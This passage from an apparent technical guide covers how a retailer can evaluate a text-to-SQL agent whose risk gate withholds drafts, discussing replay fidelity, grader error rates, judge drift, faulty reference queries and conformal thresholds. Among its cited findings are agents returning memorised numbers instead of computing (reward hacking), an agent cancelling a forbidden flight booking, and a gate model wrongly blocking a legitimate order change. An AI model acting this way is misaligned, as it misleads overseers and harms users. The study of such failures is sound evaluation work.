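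The weakest part of the method is its model of how other people react. The published figures come from a model that gives one fixed response to each situation, but real reaction times vary, and a slightly slower driver can turn a near miss into a crash. The model was also Waymo's own, so outsiders couldn't easily check it. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive", and note that future models might produce different outcomes.

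### Checking a replay against the live log

The retailer can test its replay on drafts whose live results it already knows, as Schultzberg and Ottens recommend for search systems. The evaluator reconstructs the results of real queries with the model that handled them, and compares the reconstruction with what users received. She also repeats the reconstruction to check whether the results stay the same. For ranked lists, Schultzberg and Ottens suggest measuring how many items the two lists share and how closely their orders agree.

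For the retailer, this means rerunning the 700 executed drafts on restored copies of the database. If 686 return the logged result, the replay has a mismatch rate of 2%. The evaluator can then check whether the other 14 differed because of the clock, a missing permission or something else. Her main worry should be that withheld drafts may use parts of the system that executed ones don't. If the gate always stops drafts that change data, all 700 executed drafts are read-only, so replaying them can't show how well the copy handles changes.

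Evaluators often skip the comparison with the live log and check only that the restored copies agree with each other, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp show isn't enough. They saved the state of a test environment for AI agents, restored it five times, and computed a *hash* of each copy, a short code that changes if any of the saved data changes. All 144 tests passed. To check that the hashes could detect a problem, they altered a single item in some of the saved states, such as by changing a counter or dropping the last message, and the hashes revealed all 45 alterations.

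But a hash can only cover what is in the saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp next made the environment's tools fail at random, as real tools sometimes do. A stream of random numbers determined the failures, and the saved state didn't include the current position in that stream. They restored 24 states into programs started with the original seed. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time, because every copy had restarted the random stream from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, every copy matched the live run.

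In another environment, copying a database's file back failed to restore the database because the program kept using the version in its memory, and no error message appeared. Comparing the data after the attempted restore with the original revealed the mistake. An evaluator who had checked only that the file was in place would have run every shadow query on the wrong data.

How much these failures matter depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In all 24 states, the copy and the live run got the same final grade because the test program retried failed calls until they worked. Comparing only the grades would have made the replay look perfect. Such a comparison may be good enough if the retailer only wants a success rate. But a real agent might give up after a failed call or try a different approach, and the experiment can't show how often, because it had no AI model making choices.

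An exact match also isn't necessary for estimating how often withheld drafts succeed, as long as the copy produces successes and failures at the live rate. Without a fixed seed, two live runs from the same starting point differed in 18 of the 24 states at the 20% failure rate, and a live run and a restored copy differed in 19, so the copy matched a live run about as closely as another live run did. The evaluator does need an exact replay to explain why question 412 failed.

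Zhao and colleagues limit how far the score can be off when a replayed query doesn't match what would have happened live. If restored runs can differ from live ones by at most γ in the probability of any outcome, and a share m of all cases needs rerunning, the overall rate is off by at most m × γ. The retailer reruns 30% of its questions, so if γ is 0.02, state error moves the counterfactual score by at most 0.6 percentage points. If the retailer requires a score of at least 74.5% and the true figure is 75%, that possible error is larger than the 0.5-point margin. Zhao and colleagues prove that in such a case no number of reruns can reliably show whether the score meets the requirement, so the evaluator would have to improve the restored copy.

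Nobody knows γ exactly. The 2% mismatch rate from the executed drafts is a reasonable first guess if the withheld drafts use the same parts of the system. Zhao and colleagues' restoration checks compared only the files in the sandbox, so they could have missed differences in running programs or memory. The close agreement with their live tests is better evidence that the restored states were good enough.

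### Was the alarm worth acting on?

Unlike a database query, which ends when its result comes back, a robot keeps moving. Small accidents along the way can decide whether it succeeds, so a single replay isn't enough. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) therefore replays the same moment many times.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked with simulated robot arms controlled by AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A monitor watches the arm and raises an alarm when it predicts a failure. Acting on the alarm ends the attempt early, so no one can see whether the arm would have recovered. To find out, the researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps during 1,562 ordinary runs. They then restored these checkpoints and let the arm continue, each time with a different seed and small random disturbances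 to its movements. They ran four of these branches per checkpoint at first, and 16 where the result was close. The study used 128,340 branches in total.

In one of the two main tests, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them had a checkpoint from which the arm, if it simply carried on, had at least a 50% chance of success on a cautious estimate. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also use a scripted recovery move, in which it paused, let go of the object if necessary and pulled back. Whether a failure was avoidable therefore depended on what the arm could do next.

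The verdict also depended on the deadline. For the other main model, it changed on 29 of 55 failures when the arm got a fresh time allowance at the checkpoint instead of the time left from the original one. An evaluator who lets a database agent continue from a withheld draft must also decide how many attempts and how much time the agent has left.

With the random disturbances switched off, carrying on rescued none of the 61 failures that could be replayed exactly, because the arm repeated its mistake. The figure of 14 depends on how strong the disturbances are, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose that strength instead of measuring it on real robots.

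In all 3,000 of their replay tests, a restored arm followed the recorded path exactly, but these tests didn't detect a fault in part of the data. A stricter test showed that in runs with simulated sensor noise, the arm's observations in the branches didn't match those in the original run. They corrected the fault and reran the affected branches.

Deciding whether an alarm was worth acting on also required comparing the savings from caught failures with the losses from false alarms. Suppose the response to every alarm is to stop the arm, reset it and start again. With the simplest monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress, catching a failure early saved about 87 steps, which the study counted as equivalent to 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the arm had to start over on a task it would have finished. One false alarm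 therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures.

Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches and f the share of successful runs it interrupts. The monitor breaks even when

p × d × 0.09 = (1 − p) × f × 1.24.

With p = 0.137 and d = 0.879, f is about 1%. The monitor interrupted 7.25% of successful runs, so using it was worse than ignoring it. None of the monitors in the two main tests clearly beat having no monitor. One monitor did in some tests with a deliberately weakened robot. Its largest gain came where 34% of runs failed, because more failures gave it more chances to be right.

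These results come from a simulator in which every failure was a timeout, so a missed alarm only wasted some steps. On a real robot, a failure could break something or hurt someone, so stopping early would matter far more and the same monitor might be well worth having.

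## What must the shadow grader share with the live grader?

The retailer's two success rates, 90% for executed drafts and 40% for withheld ones, came from a grader that made no mistakes, but real graders do make them. If one grader scores both groups and errs equally often on each, its mistakes shrink the 50-point gap by a predictable amount. If the groups have different graders, part of the gap may come from the graders, and the two percentages aren't enough to work out how much. A stricter shadow grader, for example, would make the withheld drafts look worse even if they were just as good as the executed ones.

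### How a grader's mistakes change the gap

Let p be the share of outputs that are truly correct. The grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Of all outputs, p × TPR are correct and pass, and (1 − p) × FPR are wrong and pass, so

measured rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, the measured pass rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5% for executed drafts and 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 44% for withheld drafts. The last column below shows the rates if the shadow grader is more lenient, with an FPR of 0.25.

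| | True rate | Reading with equal error rates | Reading if the shadow FPR is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed drafts | 90% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Withheld drafts | 40% | 44% | 53% |
| Gap in points | 50 | 42.5 | 33.5 |

When the error rates are equal, the gap between the two readings is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR (*Youden's J*). *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) derives this rule for comparing two models. Here, the measured gap is 0.85 × 50 = 42.5 points. As long as J is positive, the group with the higher true rate also gets the higher reading.

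Even with equal error rates on both groups, though, the grader's reading is 3.5 points too low for the executed drafts and 4 points too high for the withheld drafts. Its reading would be exactly right only for a group in which two-thirds of the outputs were correct.

J can also be very small. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average J of 0.41 for language-model judgments of which chatbot answer people preferred, but 0.05 for judgments of whether code was correct. A J of 0.05 would shrink the retailer's gap to 2.5 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers looks accurate when most answers are right, so a judge with high accuracy can still have a small J. A grader that passed everything would be 90% accurate on the executed drafts, but it would give both groups a score of 100%.

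The more lenient shadow grader could change the retailer's decision. The gate breaks even when c/v equals the ratio of correct to wrong withheld drafts. The true ratio is 0.67, but the estimate is 0.79 with the matched grader and 1.13 with the lenient one. If a wrong answer harms the retailer as much as a right one helps it (c/v = 1), the lenient grader's estimate would lead it to remove a gate it should have kept.

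### What has to match

A change to any part of the grading procedure, including the reference answers, can change its error rates. The draft for question 412 failed because the analyst counted orders by shipping date. A second analyst hired for the withheld questions might count by order date, get 1,284 and pass the same draft. Different reference answers can also change how agents rank. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test of 16 agents on 100 random questions from BIRD. The agent CHESS rose from seventh place to first when the researchers corrected the questions, reference queries and databases. It also came first when they replaced only the faulty reference queries.

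Both graders must also use the same rule for comparing results. Spider, another public collection of text-to-SQL questions, counts duplicate rows, as does *UniQL*, but BIRD doesn't. Any result that passes when duplicates count also passes when they don't (*ModularSQL*, 2026). So if the retailer counted duplicates only in live grading, the looser shadow rule could raise the withheld drafts' score but not lower it. The graders must also treat extra columns the same way. If a manager asks for the best-selling product and the draft also returns the number sold, the draft passes under the rule in *ABISS* (2026), which allows extra columns that don't change the answer, but fails under a rule that requires identical rows.

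If a language model does the matching, its provider can update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) warns that a falling score may then mean either that the system got worse or that the judge changed. The retailer faces this problem because it grades withheld drafts two weeks after the live ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judgments, finds that a new version of a judge can shift scores in either direction. It can also change which outputs score higher, in which case adding or subtracting a fixed number of points won't restore the old scores. The evaluator should regrade the live outputs with the version that grades the shadow ones.

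The shadow grader must also use the same judge prompt as the live grader. If only the live prompt told the judge to accept 90 for 90.0, correct withheld drafts would fail over a decimal place. Williams and colleagues avoided this mismatch when they predicted how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. They froze the grader's prompt for each kind of misbehaviour before release, then used the same prompts on live conversations afterwards.

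Some graders give a score out of 1 or 100, so the shadow and live graders must use the same pass mark. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) regraded five agents' work on a benchmark of professional tasks. The benchmark gave partial credit, but the regrade counted only a full pass. For each agent, 25 to 37 of the 97 tasks that could be regraded had originally received partial credit but failed the regrade, even though both procedures had computed the same score. Keeping the pass mark fixed doesn't help if the judge becomes more lenient. In *BenGER* (2026), a German legal reasoning benchmark, the more lenient judges scored machine-written solutions 6 to 18 points higher than the pool of human reviewers did. Changing the judge changed the pass rates but not the ranking of the systems.

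Time and row limits can turn a correct draft into a failure. A query that takes 40 seconds fails under a 30-second limit and may pass under a 60-second one. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out that SQL doesn't guarantee row order unless the query specifies it. If a row limit lets the grader read only the first 1,000 of 5,000 customers, two correct queries may give it different customers, and the draft fails.

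The evaluator also has to check that the log records the limits that actually applied. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) found seven sets of runs in which the log gave a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) per reply, but the models were allowed only 1,024. The comparison runs did have a limit of 2,048. When Wang and Sang repeated the three main sets with the higher limit, the number of tasks solved out of 100 changed by at most one.

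Both graders should see the same evidence. In another part of their study, Wang and Sang asked a person to judge whether model outputs contained an attempt to call a tool, but cut each output off at 2,400 characters. In one output the attempt began at character 2,585, so the annotator could not have labelled that output correctly. Not every difference in evidence matters this much. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly varied whether judges saw a coding agent's closing message. Li expected the message to persuade them to pass more failed work, but found no such effect.

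Finally, both graders have to use the same rule for errors and empty results. If 20 of the retailer's 300 shadow runs crash, the success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts them as failures (120 of 300) and 43% if she leaves them out (120 of 280). Sediqin and colleagues show a larger effect in a check for answers that an agent wrote down without computing. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the check flagged 25 of 97 tasks and was inconclusive on 28. The flagged rate is 25.8% with those 28 in the denominator and 36.2% without them.

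An empty result can even look like a success. If the evaluator restores a copy that is missing the March orders, a draft query for those orders and its reference query both return nothing, so the results match and even a bad draft passes. An empty record of tool calls is also ambiguous, because the agent may have decided not to act or the software may have failed to recognise its calls. When Wang and Sang changed only the software that formats a model's instructions and reads its calls, the model's score on a set of simple function-calling tasks rose from 0 to 0.96.

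### Hiding the gate's decision from the grader

An analyst who knows that the gate withheld question 412 may expect a mistake and look harder for one. The gate's score of 0.71 might similarly influence a judge model if it appears in the prompt. The evaluator should therefore remove the score, the decision and any sign that the result came from a shadow run, such as a later date. She should also put all 1,000 results in the same format and grade them in random order. Analysts should write each reference query before they see the draft.

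Crayton (2026) took similar precautions in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, a study of how language models respond to different follow-up prompts. The raters saw the responses but not the hypothesis names or the labels from the automatic grader they were checking.

Second reviews must also be even-handed. In Wang and Sang's check, the annotator disagreed with an automatic classifier on 13 of 98 outputs. They had only those 13 reviewed again, and 10 of the labels changed, all in the classifier's favour. Agreement could only rise, because nobody reviewed the cases where the two already agreed. Wang and Sang did not treat the higher agreement as evidence of reliability and brought in a second annotator. The retailer would make the same mistake if it rechecked only the withheld drafts that passed, because their success rate could then only fall.

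### The same grader can err differently on the two groups

Error rates can differ even when every part of the procedure matches, because the withheld drafts may be harder to grade. Suppose most of the wrong executed drafts use the wrong table and return numbers that are far off. The wrong withheld drafts might have subtler faults, such as including cancelled orders. In a month with no cancellations, a draft with that fault returns the right number and passes. The same grader could then have an FPR of 0.10 on the executed drafts and 0.25 on the withheld ones, as in the last column of the first table.

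Crayton found signs of this in a study that asked models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. An automatic grader decided whether each response made an unsupported claim about them. It agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. With only 48 responses for each kind, chance could explain that spread (p = 0.11).

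A larger comparison on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence that two graders can disagree more under one prompt than another. According to the automatic grader, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after a prompt that expressed confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. According to the reference labels, the difference was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. Another language model produced the reference labels, so the comparison doesn't show which grader was right.

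How well a judge grades can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the same judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. One possible reason is that judges and models share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they pass wrong answers they would have given too. If the retailer's judge and agent both tend to read "ship" as "order", the judge won't catch that mistake.

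Li separates the loss caused by an imperfect grader from the loss caused by unequal error rates between the shadow and live graders. With a shadow FPR of 0.25, the retailer's measured gap is 16.5 points too small. Of those points, 7.5 would be lost even if the error rates were equal. The other 9 are lost because the shadow grader's FPR is 0.15 higher than the live grader's and 60% of the withheld drafts are wrong.

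Errors like these can't reverse a 50-point gap, but they can reverse a small one. Suppose the retailer tries two agents on the withheld questions, and their true success rates are 42% and 40%. If the TPR is 0.95 for both, the better agent's measured success rate is 45.7% at an FPR of 0.10, while the worse agent's is 45.8% at an FPR of 0.13. Li reports a much bigger reversal on customer-service tasks, where one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignored.

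Li's agents worked on the same tasks, whereas the retailer's executed and withheld drafts answer different questions. If the grader does worse on the withheld group, the evaluator can't tell whether the questions or the drafts caused the difference. Periodically regrading a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, as *Who Drifted* proposes, will reveal a change in the grader. But Li points out that such a set can't show how the grader handles new outputs. People have to grade a sample of the withheld drafts to find that out.

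### When the live score depends on the user

Some live scores rely on information that no shadow run can produce. The retailer might count an answer as a success if the employee clicks a thumbs-up or doesn't ask the same question again within ten minutes. Nobody saw the result of question 412, so no one could react to it. If 88% of live answers satisfied the staff and 40% of withheld drafts matched their reference results, the retailer can't use the difference to judge the gate, because the two figures measure different things.

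The evaluator should either regrade the live outputs with the offline grader or drop the comparison. Regrading means ignoring staff reactions in the comparison, even though they may be closer to what the retailer cares about. The reactions are still useful for checking the offline grader. If staff keep rejecting answers it passes, the grader is probably missing something.

A model trained to predict how an employee would have reacted to each withheld result is an offline grader like any other, with its own TPR and FPR. The evaluator has to use its predictions for the live outputs too, in place of the real reactions, or she will be comparing two different measurements again.

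The offline grader can also have information that the live one lacks. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* notes that some companies lack reference queries and also have no suitable database on which to run the draft and the reference, for example because many customers share one system. Their live grader may have to judge a draft from the question and the SQL alone. If such a company later pays for reference queries and a database copy to grade its withheld drafts, it has to grade a sample of its executed drafts the same way.

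### Regrading the live outputs

To test whether the graders match, the evaluator sends the 700 executed outputs through the shadow pipeline and compares the new grades with the old ones, item by item. She first regrades the results saved from the live run, so any change must come from the grader. Then she replays the drafts and grades those results, so changes can also come from errors in the replay.

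Comparing only the totals can hide a serious mismatch. Suppose the regrade of the saved results comes out like this:

| | Shadow grader passes | Shadow grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live grader passes | 615 | 15 | 630 |
| Live grader fails | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 630 | 70 | 700 |

Both graders give a success rate of 90%, but the shadow grader passes 21% of the outputs the live grader fails and fails 2.4% of those the live grader passes. These disagreements cancel only because few of the executed drafts failed. If the same rates held for the withheld drafts, the shadow grader would give a score of 0.4 × 0.976 + 0.6 × 0.214 = 52% to a group that the live grader would score at 40%.

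The 21% rests on only 70 outputs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 32%. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of about 20% and 30% takes 292 wrong outputs in each group, so the retailer might have to combine several months of logs. It should also choose the outputs at random, because an audit of difficult cases is good for finding faults but can't show how common they are. On F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed detections, Crayton's automatic grader scored 0.92 on a balanced sample and 0.67 on one with extra difficult cases.

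Sediqin and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on 108 tasks, using the benchmark's own grading code and each agent's saved output. They couldn't regrade 11 of the tasks offline. On the rest, between 2 and 9 recorded passes per agent became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes. For Muse Spark 1.2, 9 of 22 recorded passes became failures. Random variation in the grader doesn't explain the changes, because five more regrades of the same output always gave the same verdict.

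If the retailer can't regrade some of its executed drafts, such as those that called an outside service, the evaluator should exclude drafts of that kind from both groups and report how many she dropped.

### Keeping grading runs out of the agent's log

The grader often executes queries with the same code as the agent, which can cause the log to record the grader's queries as the agent's. Wang and Sang encountered this problem while training coding models that could run tests on their own programs. The training software didn't count these test runs, so they added a counter to the function that executes code. But the procedure that graded each finished program used the same function, so the counter would have recorded grading runs as calls by the model.

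They moved the counter to the places in the program where the model's own calls begin. In one early test, the corrected counter recorded no calls under one interface and 788 under another. If the counter had stayed in the shared function, it would also have counted calls from grading runs, hiding that the model never used the tool under the first interface.

The retailer could make the same mistake with its database function. If the function logs every run, the log will contain 700 live queries, 300 shadow runs and 1,000 reference queries. Anyone who counted the agent's 1,000 drafts in that log would conclude that the gate had let them all through. The calling code should therefore label each run as live, shadow or reference before the query reaches the database.

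## How do execution checks and model judges err on unexecuted queries?

The last section's examples assumed a grader that passes 95% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, but measured rates can be far worse. Execution match can pass a wrong draft if the rows in the database happen to make its result match the reference query's, and it can fail a correct draft if the reference query is wrong. Model judges tend to pass wrong drafts that look correct.

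### Wrong queries that return the right result

Suppose a manager asks the retailer's agent for the total value of the Danish orders placed on 3 March. There were three, worth £40, £60 and £100. The agent's draft query joins the orders table to the payments table before adding up the order values. The join creates one row per payment, so the query counts an order twice if the customer paid in two instalments.

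| Payments in the database | Reference query | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| One payment per order | £200 | £200 |
| Two instalments for the £100 order | £200 | £300 |

If all three customers paid in one go, the draft returns £200 and passes. A single instalment payment would have exposed the mistake.

Whether this pass is an error depends on what the retailer wants to know. The manager would have received the right figure, so the draft is one of the good answers the gate withheld that month. But the query will give wrong totals as soon as someone pays in instalments, so the pass overstates how well the agent writes queries and how well it will do next month.

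Such a pass is wrong on either reading if the shadow copy is smaller than the live database, because the live data might have exposed the bug. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) built synthetic retail databases and planted realistic bugs in correct queries. When the database had 50 customers, 29.2% of the buggy queries still returned the right result, compared with only 0.8% when it had 500. A retailer that runs its shadow queries on a smaller copy to save money will therefore make its withheld drafts look better than they were.

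Rai and colleagues were designing a reward for training agents and didn't want it to credit queries that matched the correct answer by luck. They ran each query on the original database and usually on two altered copies that the agent never saw. One copy changed the correct answer, for example by adding new customers. The other kept the correct answer but added rows, such as instalment payments, that would expose a common bug. A query earned the full reward only if its result matched the reference query's result on every database.

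Checking queries against a randomly chosen altered copy of the data lowered the share of buggy queries given full credit from 29.5% to 16.8%, and it rejected none of 2,847 correct queries. Rai and colleagues had set a target beforehand of halving the share, which this missed. Most of the bugs that still got through involved data that was unchanged in the copy. Choosing copies to expose the planted bugs lowered the share to 1.5%, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance which bugs to expect. The copies worked much better against queries written to cheat, such as one that returns a number the agent saw earlier instead of calculating it. The share of those given full credit fell from 54.1% to 1.9%.

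If the retailer's 180 wrong withheld drafts passed as often as these buggy queries, the withheld group's measured success rate would be 58% on a single database and 50% with the altered copies, compared with a true rate of 40%. However, planted bugs may be easier or harder to catch than an agent's own mistakes. Rai and colleagues report that, for eight published text-to-SQL systems, 8.1% to 14.9% of the answers that passed on a single Spider database failed on at least one database in a larger set.

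### When the reference query is wrong

Tests on the altered copies rejected no correct queries, partly because Rai and colleagues had checked every reference query against a second, independently written program. Few evaluators do this, and when a reference query is faulty, a stricter comparison with it can fail more correct drafts.

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed test database with a search. For each draft that matched the reference query on BIRD's own database, a solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints) tried to build a database with at most five rows per table on which the two queries would return different results. When it found one, the researchers ran both queries on it to confirm the difference. Failing to find one doesn't prove the queries equivalent, since they might differ only on a larger database. The solver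 also couldn't handle about 5% of the pairs.

They applied this to ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points, and the top-ranked system dropped to third. Wrong answers that had passed by luck explain only part of this drop. When Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the top system's mismatches, the draft was at fault in only 26%. In another 10% the question had more than one reasonable reading, and in most of the rest the reference query was wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems matched the reference query on BIRD's database but differed from it on other databases. The reference query was faulty in 31 of those, and the systems were wrong in two.

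One of the faulty reference queries was supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal blood test result. Two codes in the data mean "not abnormal", but a logic error made the query exclude only one of them. On BIRD's database, it still returned the same date of birth as a correct query, so a correct draft passes there but fails the stricter check.

Correcting such mistakes in reference queries can reorder a leaderboard. CHESS, for example, rose from seventh place to first. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) scores its system against BIRD's original reference queries and labels any score that uses the 2025 corrections. When an analyst fixes a reference query, the retailer should likewise keep scoring against the original and label any score that uses the corrected version.

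Memon and colleagues also found a reason not to borrow error rates from public benchmarks. Given only a question and the name of its database, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 48% to 92% of the reference queries word for word, depending on the collection. A model that has memorised a faulty reference query could repeat the fault and pass. The retailer's private reference queries don't carry that risk, but they can still contain mistakes.

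### How the choice of check changes a gate's reported risk

A company may use execution match twice, first to set a gate's threshold and then to measure how well the gate works. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested how much the result depends on the databases behind the check. (In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides if an output is correct.)

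Their system wrote 50 drafts for each question and ran them all. It grouped the drafts that returned the same result, answered with a draft from the largest group, and used that group's share of the drafts as its confidence. If 40 of the 50 drafts agreed, the confidence was 0.8. This kind of gate decides whether to withhold the answer only after the drafts have run.

The threshold came from *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that uses graded examples to limit an average error rate. Here the limit was 10% of all questions receiving a wrong answer, with withheld answers counting as harmless. Let R be the share of the n calibration questions that receive a wrong answer at a given threshold. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

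nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10.

The second term is a small allowance for the unseen question. The guarantee holds if new questions resemble the calibration questions, but what it guarantees depends on the grader that decided which calibration answers were wrong.

Liu and colleagues used 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider, and four models specialised in SQL. They set the threshold on a random half of the questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. One check used only the database that the benchmark supplies for each topic. The other also used 24 to 59 extra databases per topic, and a draft had to match the reference query on all of them.

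When the researchers set the threshold with the single database, the gate appeared to work as promised. But the share of questions with a wrong answer was 2.7 to 10.2 points higher when they regraded the same answers with the suite, depending on the model and how they split the questions. Five other confidence measures gave similar results.

Two SQL experts also judged all 1,028 distinct answers from one set of runs for two of the models. The experts couldn't see the reference query or either check's verdict, and they had to run the queries, not just read them. The table shows the share of questions that received a wrong answer according to each grader. Within each column, the gate and the answers are the same.

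| Grader | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Suite of databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

A gate meant to allow at most 10% wrong answers let through nearly twice that share by the experts' standard. For both models, the suite came closer to the experts' judgments than the single database did, but it was too lenient on one model and too harsh on the other. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the stricter check gives an upper limit on the number of wrong answers.

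To learn why the suite rejected answers, Liu and colleagues had an AI model review the 521 that had passed on the single database. It classified only 26% as real errors and attributed 37% to vague questions, 21% to suspected faults in the reference query, and 16% to test data that a real database wouldn't contain. A wider review of 2,779 rejected answers, including some that had also failed on the single database, found more faulty reference queries. One question asked for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searched for the name in lower case and found nobody, so a correct answer failed both checks. In another case, the database stored fuel economy as text, so the reference query for the most economical car sorted the figures alphabetically and picked the wrong one.

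Other experts then audited the reference queries for a sample of the questions. Liu and colleagues estimate from this audit that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query, with a range of 12.2% to 22.8%. The auditors worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew the hypothesis, so the estimate is less independent than the blind grading of the answers.

The suite also passed many wrong answers. The experts rejected 17.7% of the XiYan-32B answers it passed and 15.1% of the Kwai-32B answers it passed. Given the suite's overall pass rates of about 86% and 74%, these figures imply that it passed roughly three-quarters of XiYan-32B's wrong answers and just over half of Kwai-32B's. It also failed about 11% and 21% of the answers the experts didn't reject. At these error rates, the retailer's 50-point gap between executed and withheld drafts would shrink to about 7 points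 with XiYan-32B's rates or 12 with Kwai-32B's.

Liu and colleagues first relabelled only the answers that the suite rejected. This made the gate look safer than claimed for all four models, because removing false alarms could only lower the error count. The expert labels, which also included accepted answers, reversed that conclusion for both models they covered.

### What the gate withholds under each check

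The choice of check also determines which answers the gate withholds. When Liu and colleagues used the suite both to group the drafts and to set the threshold, the system returned the same SQL on 97% of questions, but the gate became much stricter for three of the four models. For Kwai-32B, the system answered 17 fewer of every 100 questions. As measured by the suite, this reduced wrong answers from 20% of all questions to under 10%.

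By the experts' labels, the stricter gate had a smaller benefit. It avoided at most about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, so at least 12 of the 17 lost answers were acceptable. For the retailer, the stricter gate would be worth having only if a wrong answer did at least 2.7 times as much harm as a correct one did good. Grading with the suite alone would have put this ratio much lower.

A gate can also look better than it is when the grader uses the same databases. Suppose half the drafts for a question contain the instalment bug and half don't. On a database without instalments, all the drafts return the same result, so the gate's confidence is 100%. The grader then runs the chosen draft on that database and passes it, even if it has the bug. The missing rows inflate both the confidence and the grade, so the confidence looks like a good predictor of success.

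Liu and colleagues rated each confidence score by its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. They tested four scores based on agreement between drafts, each on four models. In all 16 combinations, the score had a higher AUROC when the grader used the same databases that were used to group the drafts. Scores based only on the probabilities the model assigned to its own text did not show this pattern.

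When the suite was also used for grading, building the score on the suite instead of the single database improved AUROC by 9.2 points for Kwai-32B and 8.3 for XiYan-32B. With the experts' independent labels, the gains were 7.0 points for Kwai-32B and 1.5 for XiYan-32B, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Part of the gain measured with the suite may have been real, and part may have come from using the same databases for scoring and grading. To judge whether its gate's scores are useful, the retailer should grade queries on data that the gate didn't use to compute those scores.

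These results come from one collection of questions and from models built on one family, Qwen. A company with clear questions and carefully checked reference queries might see much smaller errors.

### Without a reference answer

When a company has no reference queries, the simplest substitute is to check that the database accepts the code. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. It compared translations of more than 200 pieces of real code with the originals' behavior in Oracle. Between 10% and 22% of the translations that PostgreSQL accepted were incorrect. An agent that did nothing also scored well on some measures, because code that does nothing causes few errors.

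The other common substitute is a model judge that reads a record of the agent's work. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared judges with other graders on tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents handled 2,160 conversations for an airline and an online shop, and could change bookings or orders. The benchmark's grader compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent took the required actions. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, received the conversation and a log of the tool calls but not the correct answer.

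The benchmark and the judge gave the same verdict on only 56% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and these made up nearly all the disagreements.

Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. After weighting these labels to represent the full set, Im found that the benchmark's grader agreed with people on 82% of conversations and the judge on 58%. The weighted figures imply that the judge passed about 97% of the conversations that people considered successful and about 92% of those they considered failures, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups.

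In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a flight reservation that the airline's rules didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the judge passed the polite, smooth exchange. The human labels covered 11 such forbidden changes, and the judge passed all 11. It still passed 10 when Im removed a limit on how much of the conversation it could read.

In a different conversation, the judge missed the harm done by a gate, another model that checked each change before it ran. A shopper asked for a legitimate change to an order, and the agent drafted it correctly. But the gate received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status was at character 950 of a tool's reply, so the gate rejected the change five times for lack of evidence and then ended the conversation. The benchmark's grader failed the conversation, but the judge passed it even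 though the change was never made. A retailer that relied on this judge would see no harm from a gate that blocked correct drafts.

A much simpler check caught all 11 forbidden changes. For each task, it compared whether the agent should have changed the database with whether it did. This requires no model and only one yes-or-no label per task instead of a full reference answer, but it doesn't check whether a change had the right content. It missed 29 other conversations in which people found a bad decision about a change. In 25 of those, the agent had made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong.

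### Consistent judges and plausible answers

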